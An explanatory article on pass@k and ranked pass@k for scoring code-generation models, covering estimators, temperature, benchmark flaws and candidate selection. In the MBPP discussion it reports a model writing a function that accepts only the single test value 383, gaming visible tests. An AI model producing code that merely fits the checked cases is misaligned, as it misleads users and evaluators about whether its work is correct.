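# Pass@k and ranked pass@k: measuring what a code-generation system delivers

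## Generating several programs and testing them

Pass@k is the usual score for language models that write computer programs. An evaluator has the model write k programs for a task, runs them all against a set of tests, and counts the task as solved if any of them passes. Ranked pass@k is stricter. The evaluator ranks a larger batch of programs by some rule and counts the task as solved only if a correct program is among the top k. This comes closer to measuring what a user receives, whereas pass@k measures what the model can produce.

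*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) presented Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public Python code from GitHub. Codex solved 28.8% of the paper's tasks with one program per task and 70.2% with 100 (the results table has 72.3% for the second figure). Headlines tend to quote the higher figure, but many users see only one suggestion in their editor. If the editor shows the first program the model writes, it will solve about 29% of the tasks. If the model writes 100 programs and the editor shows one, the share solved depends on how well that one is chosen and can't exceed about 70%.

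The averages also don't show how much the tasks vary in difficulty. In three examples from Chen and colleagues, Codex wrote a correct function 90% of the time for adding one to every element of a list, 17% of the time for summing the odd numbers in even positions of a list, and 0.5% of the time for decoding a string whose characters had been rotated in groups of three. With 100 independent attempts, the 17% task is practically certain to yield at least one correct program, so it counts as solved, although a user who sees only one attempt gets an incorrect program five times in six. Even the 0.5% task would count as solved about 39% of the time.

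### How one model writes many different programs

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or, in code, often a symbol or a run of spaces. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The system then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability the model gave the picked token is called its token probability. The probability of a whole program is the product of its token probabilities.

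Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. This makes it deterministic, so running it 100 times on one task produces the same program each time. To get different programs, the system has to sample, which means drawing each token at random in proportion to its probability. One different token early on can change the rest of the program, because every later probability depends on the text so far. A program sampled this way is a candidate, and all the candidates generated for one task make up that task's pool.

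A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draws are. The system divides every score by the temperature τ before applying softmax, so that a token with score u has probability

$$p = \frac{e^{u/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work through an example with a vocabulary of four tokens, in which the text so far is "So long and thanks for" and the scores for the next token are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5:

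| Next token | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

At τ = 0.1 sampling is nearly greedy. At τ = 10 the model's preferences have almost vanished.

The best temperature depends on how many attempts count. For a Codex model of 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found 0.2 best when only one program counts and 0.8 best when any of 100 will do. Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, saw the same pattern in a Google model of 137 billion parameters, where higher temperatures did better within a budget of ten samples. A higher temperature makes each program a little worse on average but makes the programs more varied, which raises the chance that at least one of many will pass.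 The one-program and 100-program scores in a paper may therefore come from differently tuned systems, and the setting that produced the higher score is not the one to use for a single good suggestion.

### Why tests replaced text comparison

Researchers used to judge whether a candidate was correct by comparing it with a reference program written by a person. Some required an exact match, while others used BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how many short runs of tokens two texts share.

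Neither works well for code, because the same behaviour can take many forms. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "if (b)" and "if (b == true)", which do the same thing when b is a true-or-false value. *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages* (Lachaux, Roziere and colleagues, 2020) presents TransCoder, a model that translates functions between C++, Java and Python. Only 3.1% of its translations from C++ to Java matched the reference exactly, but 60.9% returned the right outputs, so exact matching would have rejected about nineteen in every twenty correct translations.

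BLEU can even rise as a model solves fewer problems. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) scored the model GPT-Neo on introductory, interview-level and competition problems. As difficulty increased, its BLEU score rose from 27.1 to 29.1 to 29.3, while the share of problems it solved fell from 3.9% to 0.57% to zero.

So researchers moved to functional correctness, where a program counts as correct if it passes a set of unit tests. A unit test runs the program on a chosen input and checks the output. Chen and colleagues point out that programmers also judge code this way.

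Scoring tests determine whether a program counts as correct in the evaluation, and the system under evaluation should not have access to them. The system may run visible tests while it is choosing which program to submit. Selection is difficult only because the system can't run the scoring tests. If it could, it would try each candidate and submit one that passes, and pass@k would equal the probability that the user receives a correct program.

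Three collections of Python tasks, all from 2021, carried the founding experiments:

- HumanEval, from Chen and colleagues, has 164 problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Its authors wrote the problems by hand because GitHub, and therefore the training data, already held solutions to so many published ones.
- MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), from Austin and colleagues, has 974 short tasks meant for entry-level programmers, with three tests each.
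- APPS, from Hendrycks and colleagues, has 10,000 problems from programming websites, ranging from beginners' exercises to competition questions. The half set aside for evaluation averages 21.2 tests per problem.

APPS and MBPP differ in whether the model sees the tests used for scoring. APPS descriptions include a few worked examples that a system can use as visible tests, and the evaluator scores programs with a larger set. In MBPP, the prompt shows the model the same three tests that the evaluator uses for scoring, so an incorrect program occasionally passes by fitting only those tests. For example, one task asks for a function that recognises Woodall numbers, a particular integer sequence, and 383 is the only Woodall number in its three tests. The model wrote a function that accepts 383 and rejects everything else.

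Such outright cheating was rare, but weak tests were a more common problem. Austin and colleagues wrote harder tests for 50 of the tasks. The model's programs passed the original tests on 33 of these tasks and the harder tests on 29, which suggests that about 12% of the apparent solutions were wrong.

All three benchmarks are old, and the models in the original experiments were weak by present standards. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the field, reports that frontier models now score 95% or more on HumanEval and MBPP, and that most of the remaining errors are faults in the datasets. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) also finds that these two benchmarks no longer separate models effectively. Their best-known successor, SWE-bench Verified, which uses real issues from software projects, is also becoming less useful. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*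 (2026) calls it increasingly contaminated and recommends a newer version.

For the strongest models, the gap between one attempt and several can be small. *Benchmarking the Quantum Leap* (2026) tested 15 models on writing programs for quantum computers, and the strongest gained at most about 6 points from having five attempts instead of one. GPT-6 Astra gained nothing on three of four suites. But models specialised for quantum programming gained up to 38 points, enough to reorder the lower half of the leaderboard. How much the number of attempts matters therefore depends on the model and the task.

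### From a search budget to pass@k

The practice of counting several attempts began in a setting where making them was part of the task. Kulal and colleagues wanted to turn pseudocode, a line-by-line description of a program in plain English, into working C++. Their system received the pseudocode together with some public tests, and it worked as follows:

1. For each line of pseudocode, a translation model proposed up to 100 lines of C++, each with a probability.
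2. The system joined the most probable line for each position into a program, compiled it and ran it on the public tests.
3. If the program failed, the system moved on to the next most probable combination, and so on until a program passed every public test or the budget ran out.
4. It handed over one final program, which had to pass both the public tests and a set of hidden ones.

Each trial consisted of one compilation and one run on the public tests, and the measure was "success rate at B", the share of programs that the system got right within B trials. Search was useful because one wrong line is enough to make a program fail. The translation model got about 85% of individual lines right, but the programs averaged nearly 15 lines, so only about a tenth of them would be correct if errors were independent. The top translation succeeded 25.6% of the time according to the paper's abstract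 (24.6% according to its introduction), presumably because errors cluster in the harder programs.

With a budget of 100 compilations, success rose to 44.7% for the best version of the search, which also used compiler errors to guess which line was at fault and made the system less likely to try that line again. Kulal and colleagues also calculated a ceiling on success, based on how often the proposed lines included a correct one for every position. It was 55.2% on problems new to the model and 71.4% on pseudocode by new writers. With 3,000 trials, the search reached only 40.3% and 60.7%, respectively.

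The 44.7% and Codex's 70.2% both involve 100 attempts, but they measure different things. Kulal and colleagues' system tried programs in order of probability instead of drawing them at random. It used public tests to choose one program before the hidden tests were run. A user with the same public tests and a limit of 100 attempts could expect the same 44.7% success rate.

A year later, Lachaux and colleagues reported both kinds of count on the same pool. TransCoder generated ten translations of each function by beam search, a method that keeps several partial outputs going at once and extends the most probable. They then counted how often any of the ten was correct, and how often the one with the highest log-probability was:

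| Translation | Greedy decoding | Most probable of 10 | Any of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ to Java | 60.9% | 65.1% | 73.4% |
| C++ to Python | 44.5% | 46.9% | 62.0% |
| Java to C++ | 80.9% | 79.8% | 89.3% |
| Java to Python | 35.0% | 49.0% | 64.4% |
| Python to C++ | 32.2% | 32.4% | 49.6% |
| Python to Java | 24.7% | 36.6% | 51.1% |

The last two columns differ by 8 to 17 points. This gap is the share of functions for which the model found a correct translation but gave a wrong one a higher probability. From Java to C++, generating ten translations and taking the most probable did slightly worse than greedy decoding. Lachaux and colleagues thought it better in practice to check that a translation compiles, or to create unit tests from the original function, than to choose by probability.

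Chen and colleagues applied the count to general-purpose language models in 2021, under the name pass@k, and credited it to the pseudocode work. They generated 200 candidates per task and estimated the score from the number that passed, because drawing and checking only k programs gives noisy results. Their version dropped the search and the separation between tests for choosing a program and tests for judging it. A task counted as solved if any of the k candidates passed the scoring tests, and the system did not have to identify which one.

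Chen and colleagues defend this way of counting by arguing that real programming involves repeated attempts and bug fixes, and that drawing many candidates and keeping one that passes roughly imitates this. Austin and colleagues make a similar point about MBPP, where the model solved 59.6% of tasks with at least one of 80 samples, although only about 17% of all samples were correct. They say that in practice one could automatically discard the programs that fail the tests. Both arguments are sound for a user who has good tests. Many of the solved MBPP tasks had only one or two correct programs among the 80, so a user without tests would have had little chance of picking a correct one.

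Chen and colleagues write that pass@k can be read as the result of letting an oracle that already knows the unit tests pick the best of k samples. They also describe a case with no oracle, an autocomplete tool where the user types a prompt, no unit tests exist, and showing more than one completion would overwhelm the user. For that case they tried ranking the candidates by the model's own token probabilities. Ranking by the average log-probability per token beat picking at random, but ranking by the sum of the log-probabilities could do slightly worse than random.

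## How to compute pass@k and what it measures

Suppose a model has a fixed probability p of writing a correct program each time it attempts a certain task. All of k independent attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one passes is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A benchmark's score is the average of this over its tasks. Since p is unknown, the evaluator must estimate the score from a finite number of programs. Drawing only k candidates per task gives an estimate that is right on average but noisy, because each task contributes either a one or a zero. Chen and colleagues use a larger pool of n candidates for each task, count the c correct ones, and calculate how often a random draw of k from the pool would include at least one correct candidate.

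### Counting the draws that fail

There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to draw k candidates from a pool of n. A draw fails only if all k candidates come from the n − c wrong ones, which can happen in $\binom{n-c}{k}$ ways. The estimate for the task is therefore

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If a pool has 10 candidates, 2 of them correct, and k is 3, there are 120 possible draws. Of these, 56 contain only wrong programs, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120 = 0.533. If the pool has fewer than k wrong programs, every draw includes a correct one and the estimate is 1. When k is 1, the formula reduces to c/n.

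With realistic pools the binomial coefficients become enormous: $\binom{200}{100}$ is about 9 × 10^58. Most of the factors cancel, however, and what remains is a short product with one factor for each correct candidate:

$$\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}=\prod_{i=n-c+1}^{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{i}\right)$$

In the example, i takes the values 9 and 10, and the product is (1 − 3/9)(1 − 3/10) = 0.467, the same as 56/120. In Python:

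```python
def estimate_pass_at_k(pool_size, num_correct, k):
    if k > pool_size:
        raise ValueError("k cannot exceed the pool size")
    miss = 1.0
    for i in range(pool_size - num_correct + 1, pool_size + 1):
        miss *= 1 - k / i
    return 1 - miss
```

The check at the top guards against a k larger than n. The script that Chen and colleagues published returns 1 whenever n − c is smaller than k. That is correct as long as k is no larger than n, but if someone asks for pass@20 from 10 candidates, the script returns 1 for every task, even those with no correct candidate.

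The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many pools equals the true pass@k. Any k positions chosen before the pool is generated will hold k independent attempts, which all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The ratio of binomials is the share of all such sets in which every attempt fails. Since each set has the same probability of failing, the expected value of that share is also (1 − p)^k. Chen and colleagues reach the same result in their appendix by summing over every possible value of c.

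### Why the shortcut comes out low

For the pool of 10 with 2 correct, estimating p as c/n and using it in the first formula gives 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488 instead of 0.533. This is equivalent to putting each candidate back in the pool before drawing the next, so the same wrong program can turn up twice. The chance of drawing three wrong programs is 0.8³ with replacement but only 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 without it, because each wrong program drawn leaves fewer wrong ones in the pool.

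That comparison concerns a single pool. Over many pools, the shortcut is biased because the curve (1 − x)^k is convex when k is 2 or more. This means that the average of its values at several points is higher than its value at the average point. Since the observed rate c/n varies around p from pool to pool, the average of (1 − c/n)^k is higher than (1 − p)^k, and the shortcut overstates the chance of failure on average.

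For example, if p is 0.5 and n and k are both 2, the true pass@2 is 0.75. A quarter of pools have no correct candidate, half have one and a quarter have two. The shortcut gives these pools 0, 0.75 and 1, which average 0.625. The unbiased estimator gives them 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.75, the true value.

Chen and colleagues report the same thing from their own comparison, calling the shortcut "a consistent underestimate" and finding that the gap doesn't fully close even when n is more than five times k. The bias is in the average, so a single lucky pool can still give too high a figure. The gap can be large even at the pool size they used, 200 candidates. For a task with p = 0.01, the true pass@100 is 0.634, but the shortcut averages about 0.547 at that size. The bias also shrinks as the pool grows, so if two laboratories tested the same model, the one that generated more candidates would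 on average report a higher score.

### Equal pass@1, unequal pass@10

*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie et al., 2025) compares two imaginary models that both have a pass@1 of 50%. The first has a 50% success rate on every task. The second always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half. The first model's pass@10 is 1 − 0.5^10, or 99.9%, while the second model's pass@k is 50% for every k.

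So pass@1 does not determine pass@k. These two models are the extremes. For a given pass@1, pass@k is highest when every task has the same success rate and lowest when the model always solves some tasks and never solves the rest. Codex was much closer to the lower extreme. Chen and colleagues measured a pass@1 of 28.8% and a pass@10 of 46.8%. If Codex had had a 28.8% success rate on every task, its pass@10 would have been about 97%.

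This is also why the evaluator has to apply the estimator to each task and then average the results. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, warn that applying it to a pooled success rate generally gives a different quantity. For Codex, pooling would give something like the 97%.

The ranking of two systems can reverse as k grows. In Chen and colleagues' results, the autocomplete product Tabnine beat the smallest Codex model at pass@1 (2.58% to 2.00%) and pass@10 (4.35% to 3.62%), but lost at pass@100 (7.59% to 8.58%). HumanEval has 164 tasks, so a one-percentage-point difference amounts to less than two tasks, and this reversal could be noise.

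A formula from Dragoi and colleagues shows what a large k rewards. Let G(τ) be the share of tasks on which the model's success rate is at least τ (here a threshold, not the temperature). Then

$$\text{pass@}k=\int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,G(\tau)\,d\tau$$

When k is 1, every threshold has the same weight. When k is 100, 63% of the weight falls on thresholds below 1% and over 99% on thresholds below 5%. Raising a task's success rate from 1% to 2% lifts its pass@100 from 63% to 87%. Raising another task's success rate from 50% to 100% has no measurable effect on its pass@100, although a user who sees one program would notice only this second improvement. As k grows without limit, the score approaches the share of tasks that the model has any chance of solving.

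A large k rewards variety when that variety gives the model some chance of solving a task on which its most likely program is wrong. For a given k, pass@k on a single task depends only on p, so ten correct programs count the same whether they are copies of one another or use ten different algorithms.

Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pass@k*, looked at how training affects this. They trained three models by reinforcement learning, in which programs that pass their tests earn a reward, and measured how similar each model's programs were with JPlag, a tool for detecting plagiarism in code. The table gives average changes from the untrained models, in percentage points:

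| What the training rewarded | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 | Tasks on which programs became more varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each correct program | +9.5 | +11.5 | +10.6 | 36% |
| A group with at least one correct program | +4.5 | +11.3 | +12.4 | 67% |
| Each correct program, plus a bonus for avoiding near-duplicates | +16.4 | +19.7 | +17.3 | 77% |

Rewarding the group instead of the individual program lowered pass@1 by five points and raised pass@100 by about two. But the third row suggests that there doesn't have to be a tradeoff between variety and reliability, at least in models of this size (4 to 8 billion parameters).

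*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that pass@1 and success with many attempts can even move in opposite directions after such training. It recommends reporting the whole pass@k curve, with k at 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256.

### Choosing the temperature for k

Temperature changes p, so it changes pass@k. The best temperature tends to rise with k (from 0.2 to 0.8 in the Codex experiments). The usual explanation is that a higher temperature gives more varied candidates.

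Jeong (2026) points out in *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* that for any single task, the best temperature is the same for every k. Since 1 − (1 − p)^k always rises with p, the temperature that gives the highest success rate p is best at every k. The best temperature for a benchmark can change with k only because tasks respond differently to temperature, and a larger k gives more weight to the tasks with low success rates.

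Jeong gives an example that can be worked by hand. Let t be a temperature setting between 0 and 1. Half of the tasks are easy, with a success rate of 0.60 − 0.30t, and half are hard, with a success rate of 0.25 + 0.15t. Raising the temperature hurts the easy tasks twice as much as it helps the hard ones, so t = 0 is best for one attempt. With ten attempts the easy tasks are almost certain to succeed anyway, and the best setting is about 0.67:

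| Setting | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| t = 0 | 42.5% | 97.2% |
| t = 0.67 | 37.5% | 99.0% |

The best setting can also fall as k grows. In Jeong's second example, only a fifth of the tasks are easy, with a success rate of 0.7 − 0.6t, and the rest have a success rate of 0.2 + 0.6t. The best t is 1 for a single attempt and approaches 0.42 for large k, because the supposedly easy tasks are the harder ones at t = 1 and a larger k gives them more weight. The rise seen with Codex therefore reflects how models and benchmarks tend to behave and doesn't follow from the definition of pass@k.

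In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) measured this behaviour in four open models on programming, mathematics and multiple-choice questions, typically with 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. Nearly every question had a single best temperature, and success rates fell on either side of it. For some questions the best temperature was zero, because greedy decoding already solved them.

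No fixed temperature did well at every k. The best possible mixture of temperatures beat each fixed setting by about 10% for at least some values of k, but a single temperature, retuned for each k, recovered most of that advantage. Orly and colleagues explain that the score depends mostly on questions that need roughly k attempts, because questions that need far fewer are solved at almost any sensible temperature and those that need far more are nearly always missed. Questions of similar difficulty also tend to share a range of good temperatures, so a single temperature can work well for each k. When choosing a temperature for a system, it is therefore more important to know the number of attempts than to know exactly how hard the tasks will be.

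Tuning the temperature for each k is reasonable, but then no single setting produces all the published scores. Chen and colleagues report Tabnine figures from temperatures of 0.4 and 0.8, and for GPT-Neo they report the best result from three temperatures. A tool that draws 100 candidates at 0.8 and shows the user one at random will generally score below the pass@1 obtained at a tuned temperature of 0.2. Any method of choosing among those candidates should be compared with random choice at 0.8.

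The alternative is to hold the temperature fixed. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) uses 0.6 for every k up to 32. A single system can achieve the resulting curve, but the curve understates what a system with a tuned temperature could do at the smallest and largest k.

### Errors that inflate or distort the score

Pass@k estimates are noisy when there are too few candidates. When n equals k, only one draw is possible, so the estimate for each task is either 0 or 1. For a task with p = 0.2, the standard error of the pass@3 estimate is 0.50 with 3 candidates and 0.25 with 10. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) calculates worst-case margins of error for its own benchmarks and settles on an n of two to four times k. Chen and colleagues used 200 candidates for pass@100, which is at the bottom of that range.

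Some evaluators fit a curve to estimate pass@k for k greater than n, but a small pool of samples can't distinguish a very hard task from an impossible one. A task with a success rate of 0.2% will nearly always yield 0 correct samples out of 16, yet its pass@1000 is about 86%.

Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that, with n attempts per task, the counts of correct attempts generally determine a benchmark's pass@k only up to k = n, even with unlimited tasks. They then used public records of 10,000 attempts per task, on mathematics and programming-contest problems, to calculate which failure rates at k = 1,000 would be compatible with the counts from only 16 attempts per task. Depending on the model and benchmark, the highest compatible rate was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest. A fitted curve may still give good predictions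 for k > n, but what it adds to the counts comes from its assumptions.

**Counting tests as candidates.** In the estimator, n is the number of complete programs. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) criticises implementations that use the number of unit tests instead. Suppose an agent submits one program and it passes 4 of 10 tests. Setting n = 10 and c = 4 gives a "pass@5" of 0.976. A program that passes 2 of 5 tests gets 1.000. Both programs are wrong, so the correct values for each are n = 1 and c = 0, and pass@5 can't be estimated from one attempt.

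Jiang and colleagues describe this as current practice, but they demonstrate it on their own CodeBench and on synthetic data and don't name a published benchmark that makes the mistake, so it is unclear how common it is. Their small trial on five real tasks from SWE-bench Verified does show why passing tests should not be confused with solving tasks. A coding agent passed 80% of the hidden tests on average but solved only one of the five tasks.

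Each extra attempt is another chance for weak tests to accept a wrong program. If a wrong program has a 1% chance of passing, a task the model can't do at all will count as solved 63% of the time at k = 100. Sampling with a large k will turn up programs like the MBPP one that recognised only the number 383.

Small answer spaces also inflate pass@k, because guesses can succeed. Dragoi and colleagues describe a set of probability problems whose test answers take only 30 different values. An untrained model reached a pass@k of 100% on it with 8,192 attempts. Guessing among 30 equally likely answers would succeed within 100 attempts 97% of the time. Programs are usually harder to guess because they have to get several outputs right at once, but a function that returns only true or false can pass by chance if there are few tests. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO* prefers values of k between 2 and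 32 for this reason. A lower k reduces the effect of weak tests on the score, but the tests can still accept wrong programs.

### Measuring the uncertainty, or replacing the score

Pass@k scores usually appear without error bars. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, objected that the score had no closed formula for its variance, so that evaluators had to fall back on repeated resampling. Milletarì and Kundu now give an exact one. For a task with failure probability q = 1 − p, the variance of the estimate is

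$$\sum_{r=0}^{k} w_r\,q^{2k-r}\;-\;q^{2k},\qquad w_r=\binom{n-k}{k-r}\binom{k}{r}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The weight w_r is the probability that two random draws of k candidates from the same pool share exactly r candidates. Draws that share more candidates are more likely to succeed or fail together, so the pool's many possible draws add less evidence.

In practice the evaluator has to substitute the observed failure rate for q, which is unreliable at the extremes. If no candidate passes, the formula gives an error of zero. But 0 correct out of 200 is still compatible, at the 95% level, with a success rate of about 1.5%, which would mean a pass@100 of 78% on the task.

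The choice of tasks is a second source of uncertainty, and generating more candidates doesn't reduce it. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts each. The average success rate was 48%, with a standard error of 7.3 points as an estimate for the wider population of such tasks. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 points, almost three times too small. An evaluator can ignore this source when measuring how a model does on HumanEval's own tasks, but not when inferring how it will do on other programming tasks.

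Hariri and colleagues propose replacing pass@k for ranking models. They start from a prior belief about each success rate, update it with the observed results, and report an average with a credible interval, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability. They declare a winner only when the intervals don't overlap. If the prior treats all success rates as equally likely, their method ranks models in the same order as pass@1, the plain average. They tested 11 models on four mathematics contests and measured how many attempts per question each method needed before its ranking settled into the ranking from 80 attempts. On one contest, their method needed about 27 attempts on average and pass@k about 49. On two others, the pass@k ranking often didn't settle at all.

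The reference ranking in that test ordered models by average success, so the experiment shows that pass@k is a slow way to find the model with the best pass@1. The experiment is weaker evidence against using pass@k to measure what several attempts can achieve, because there may be a real difference between two models there, as the pair with equal pass@1 shows.

Other proposals also use repeated attempts but measure reliability. Dragoi and colleagues suggest reporting G(τ) directly, as Cover@τ. In their mathematics tests, models trained with GRPO and GSPO had nearly the same pass@1, at 17.9% and 18.0%. The GRPO model reached a success rate of at least 20% on more problems (22.7% against 20.3%), while the GSPO model reached at least 80% on more problems (15.4% against 12.0%).

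A stricter score, pass^k, is the probability that all k attempts succeed. Its estimator, $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, is the fraction of possible draws of k candidates in which every candidate is correct. Pass^k reverses the order of the two imaginary models with a pass@1 of 50%. At k = 10, the model that solves every problem half the time scores 0.1%, while the model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest still scores 50%.

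Milletarì and Kundu recommend reporting pass@1, pass@k and pass^k together. They tested an agent built on the open model Qwen-3.8-27b on about 500 business tasks before and after reinforcement learning. Training raised pass@1 by 4 to 15 points, depending on the type of business, and also raised pass^k, but it barely changed pass@20. The agent had mostly become more reliable on tasks it could already do sometimes, and pass@20 alone would not have shown that improvement.

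## How to score a system that must choose

*The Cream Rises to the Top* (2025), a paper on generating code in Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, criticises pass@k for leaving out the choice among candidates. To include that choice in the score, the evaluator makes the system choose before running the scoring tests:

1. The model generates n candidates for the task.
2. A selector puts them in order. A selector is any rule for ordering or choosing candidates that doesn't use the scoring tests. It may use visible tests, the model's own probabilities or a second model.
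3. The evaluator keeps the top k candidates and discards the rest.
4. The evaluator runs the scoring tests on those k and counts the task as solved if at least one passes.

Ranked pass@k is the share of tasks solved this way. The definition comes from Inala, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Fault-Aware Neural Code Rankers*, who needed it to evaluate CodeRanker, a trained model that predicts whether a program is correct without running it. In Python:

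```python
def ranked_pass_at_k(results, k):
    return sum(any(task[:k]) for task in results) / len(results)
```

Here `results` holds one list per task, in the selector's order, with 1 for a correct candidate and 0 for a wrong one.

### Programs generated and programs shown

Ranked pass@k depends on the pool size n, which determines how much computing the system does, and on k, which determines how many programs the user has to look at. Because n is part of the system, changing it changes what the evaluator is measuring, whereas in ordinary pass@k it affects only the precision of the estimate.

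Contestants in programming contests can write any number of drafts but lose points for wrong submissions. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) builds this distinction into its score, n@k, which is the percentage of problems solved "using n submissions from k samples per problem". The system may choose its submissions using anything a contestant can see, including the example tests in the problem statement, but not the hidden tests.

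AlphaCode's n@k notation reverses the letters used here, with n for the number of submissions and k for the size of the pool. Its 10@100k is ranked pass@10 with a pool of 100,000 samples, and pass@k is the special case k@k, in which the system submits every sample.

AlphaCode's largest model solved 21.0% of the validation problems when it chose ten submissions per problem from a pool of 1,000 samples, and 34.2% when it chose them from a pool of a million. Reporting only the number of submissions would hide this 13-point difference.

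### What limits the score

On any one pool of n candidates, ranked pass@k can't exceed pass@n, because a correct candidate in the top k is also in the pool. When k equals n, the two scores are the same. *CODET* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) chooses from 100 candidates on HumanEval and leaves out its own ranked pass@100 for this reason.

Ranked pass@k also has a lower limit, which is the share of tasks with fewer than k wrong candidates in the pool. On these tasks, the top k must include a correct candidate, however bad the selector is. For k = 1, these are the tasks on which every candidate is correct.

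Ordinary pass@k lies between these limits, and ranked pass@k can fall on either side of it. If a task has at least one correct candidate and at least k wrong ones, its pass@k is strictly between 0 and 1. Its ranked pass@k is 1 if the selector puts a correct candidate first and 0 if it puts all the correct ones last. A random order gives pass@k on average, because its top k candidates are a random draw from the pool. *Top Pass* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2024) likewise interprets the pass@k estimator as the expected result for a user who tests k candidates in random order.

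The score can land on both sides of pass@k for the same selector. When Inala and colleagues ranked programs from the open model GPT-J, the results on two benchmarks were:

| Benchmark | pass@1 | Ranked pass@1 | pass@5 | Ranked pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1% | 11.6% | 19.1% | 18.9% |
| MBPP | 12.1% | 14.2% | 28.9% | 28.2% |

The ranker improved the first choice, but its top five did very slightly worse than five random candidates. The differences at k = 5 are small enough to be noise, but similarity among the chosen programs could also cause a real drop. A selector that scores each candidate separately tends to give near-copies similar scores, so its top five may contain the same mistake five times.

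The second candidate matters only if the first is wrong, so a good second choice should differ from the first. In *Lightweight reranking for language model generations*, Jain, Deoras and colleagues (2023) describe a selector that gives higher scores to candidates that resemble the rest of the pool, but after each choice subtracts points for resembling the candidates already chosen. They report that this does much better than plain ranking when k is greater than 1. AlphaCode and CodeT get a similar effect by grouping programs that behave alike and taking one from each group.

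### The selection gap in a worked example

An oracle, which always finds a correct candidate if there is one, scores pass@n on a pool of n. The selection gap is the oracle's score minus the selector's score on the same pool. To see how much of the possible improvement a selector achieves, the evaluator can calculate the share of the gap recovered:

$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{\text{selector}-\text{random choice}}{\text{oracle}-\text{random choice}}$$

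Random choice here means pass@k on the same pool, for the same k as the selector. A share of 1 means the selector matches the oracle, 0 means it does no better than random choice, and a negative share means it does worse.

Suppose a selector has ranked five candidates for each of four tasks:

| Task | Results in ranked order | Random choice, k = 1 | Ranked, k = 1 | Random choice, k = 2 | Ranked, k = 2 | Oracle |
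|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.40 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Choosing a candidate at random gives the user a correct program 30% of the time, while this selector does so 25% of the time. The selector gets task A right, which gains 0.2 of a task because random choice would have been right four times in five. It loses 0.2 on each of B and C, where random choice would have found the one correct program one time in five. The share recovered is (0.25 − 0.30)/(0.75 − 0.30), or −11%.

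When the selector shows two programs, they include the correct one for B, and the score rises to 0.50, against 0.45 for random choice. The share recovered is now 17%. At k = 3 the selector again scores below random choice, 0.50 against 0.55, because its third choices solve no additional problems.

At k = 1, the system fails on three of the four tasks, for two different reasons. On B and C, the model wrote a correct program but the selector didn't choose it. These two tasks account for the selection gap of 0.50 between the system's score of 0.25 and the oracle's 0.75. On D, the pool contained no correct program, so only a better model or a larger pool could help.

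Four tasks are far too few to judge a selector. If the order were random, the score at k = 1 would be 0.25 or lower about 70% of the time, and the score at k = 2 would be 0.50 or higher about 64% of the time.

Removing task D would raise every average in the table but leave the share recovered unchanged, because random choice, the selector and the oracle all score zero on it. Removing a task on which every candidate is correct would also leave the share unchanged. So the share depends only on tasks with both correct and wrong candidates, while the gain in percentage points also depends on how many other tasks the benchmark contains.

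This helps in interpreting Inala and colleagues' results on APPS. Their validation set contained only tasks for which Codex had written at least one correct program in 100, so the oracle scored 100% by construction. CodeRanker raised the score for one program from 26% to 39.6% on the validation set, but only from 3.8% to 4.5% on the test set, where the oracle scored 24.1%. Leaving unsolved tasks out of the validation set explains part of the difference between the gains of 13.6 and 0.7 points. But the share of the gap to the oracle's score that the ranker recovered also fell, from 18% to about 3%, so the ranker was less effective on the test tasks. These were harder, and the researchers had used the validation set to pick the best version of the ranker.

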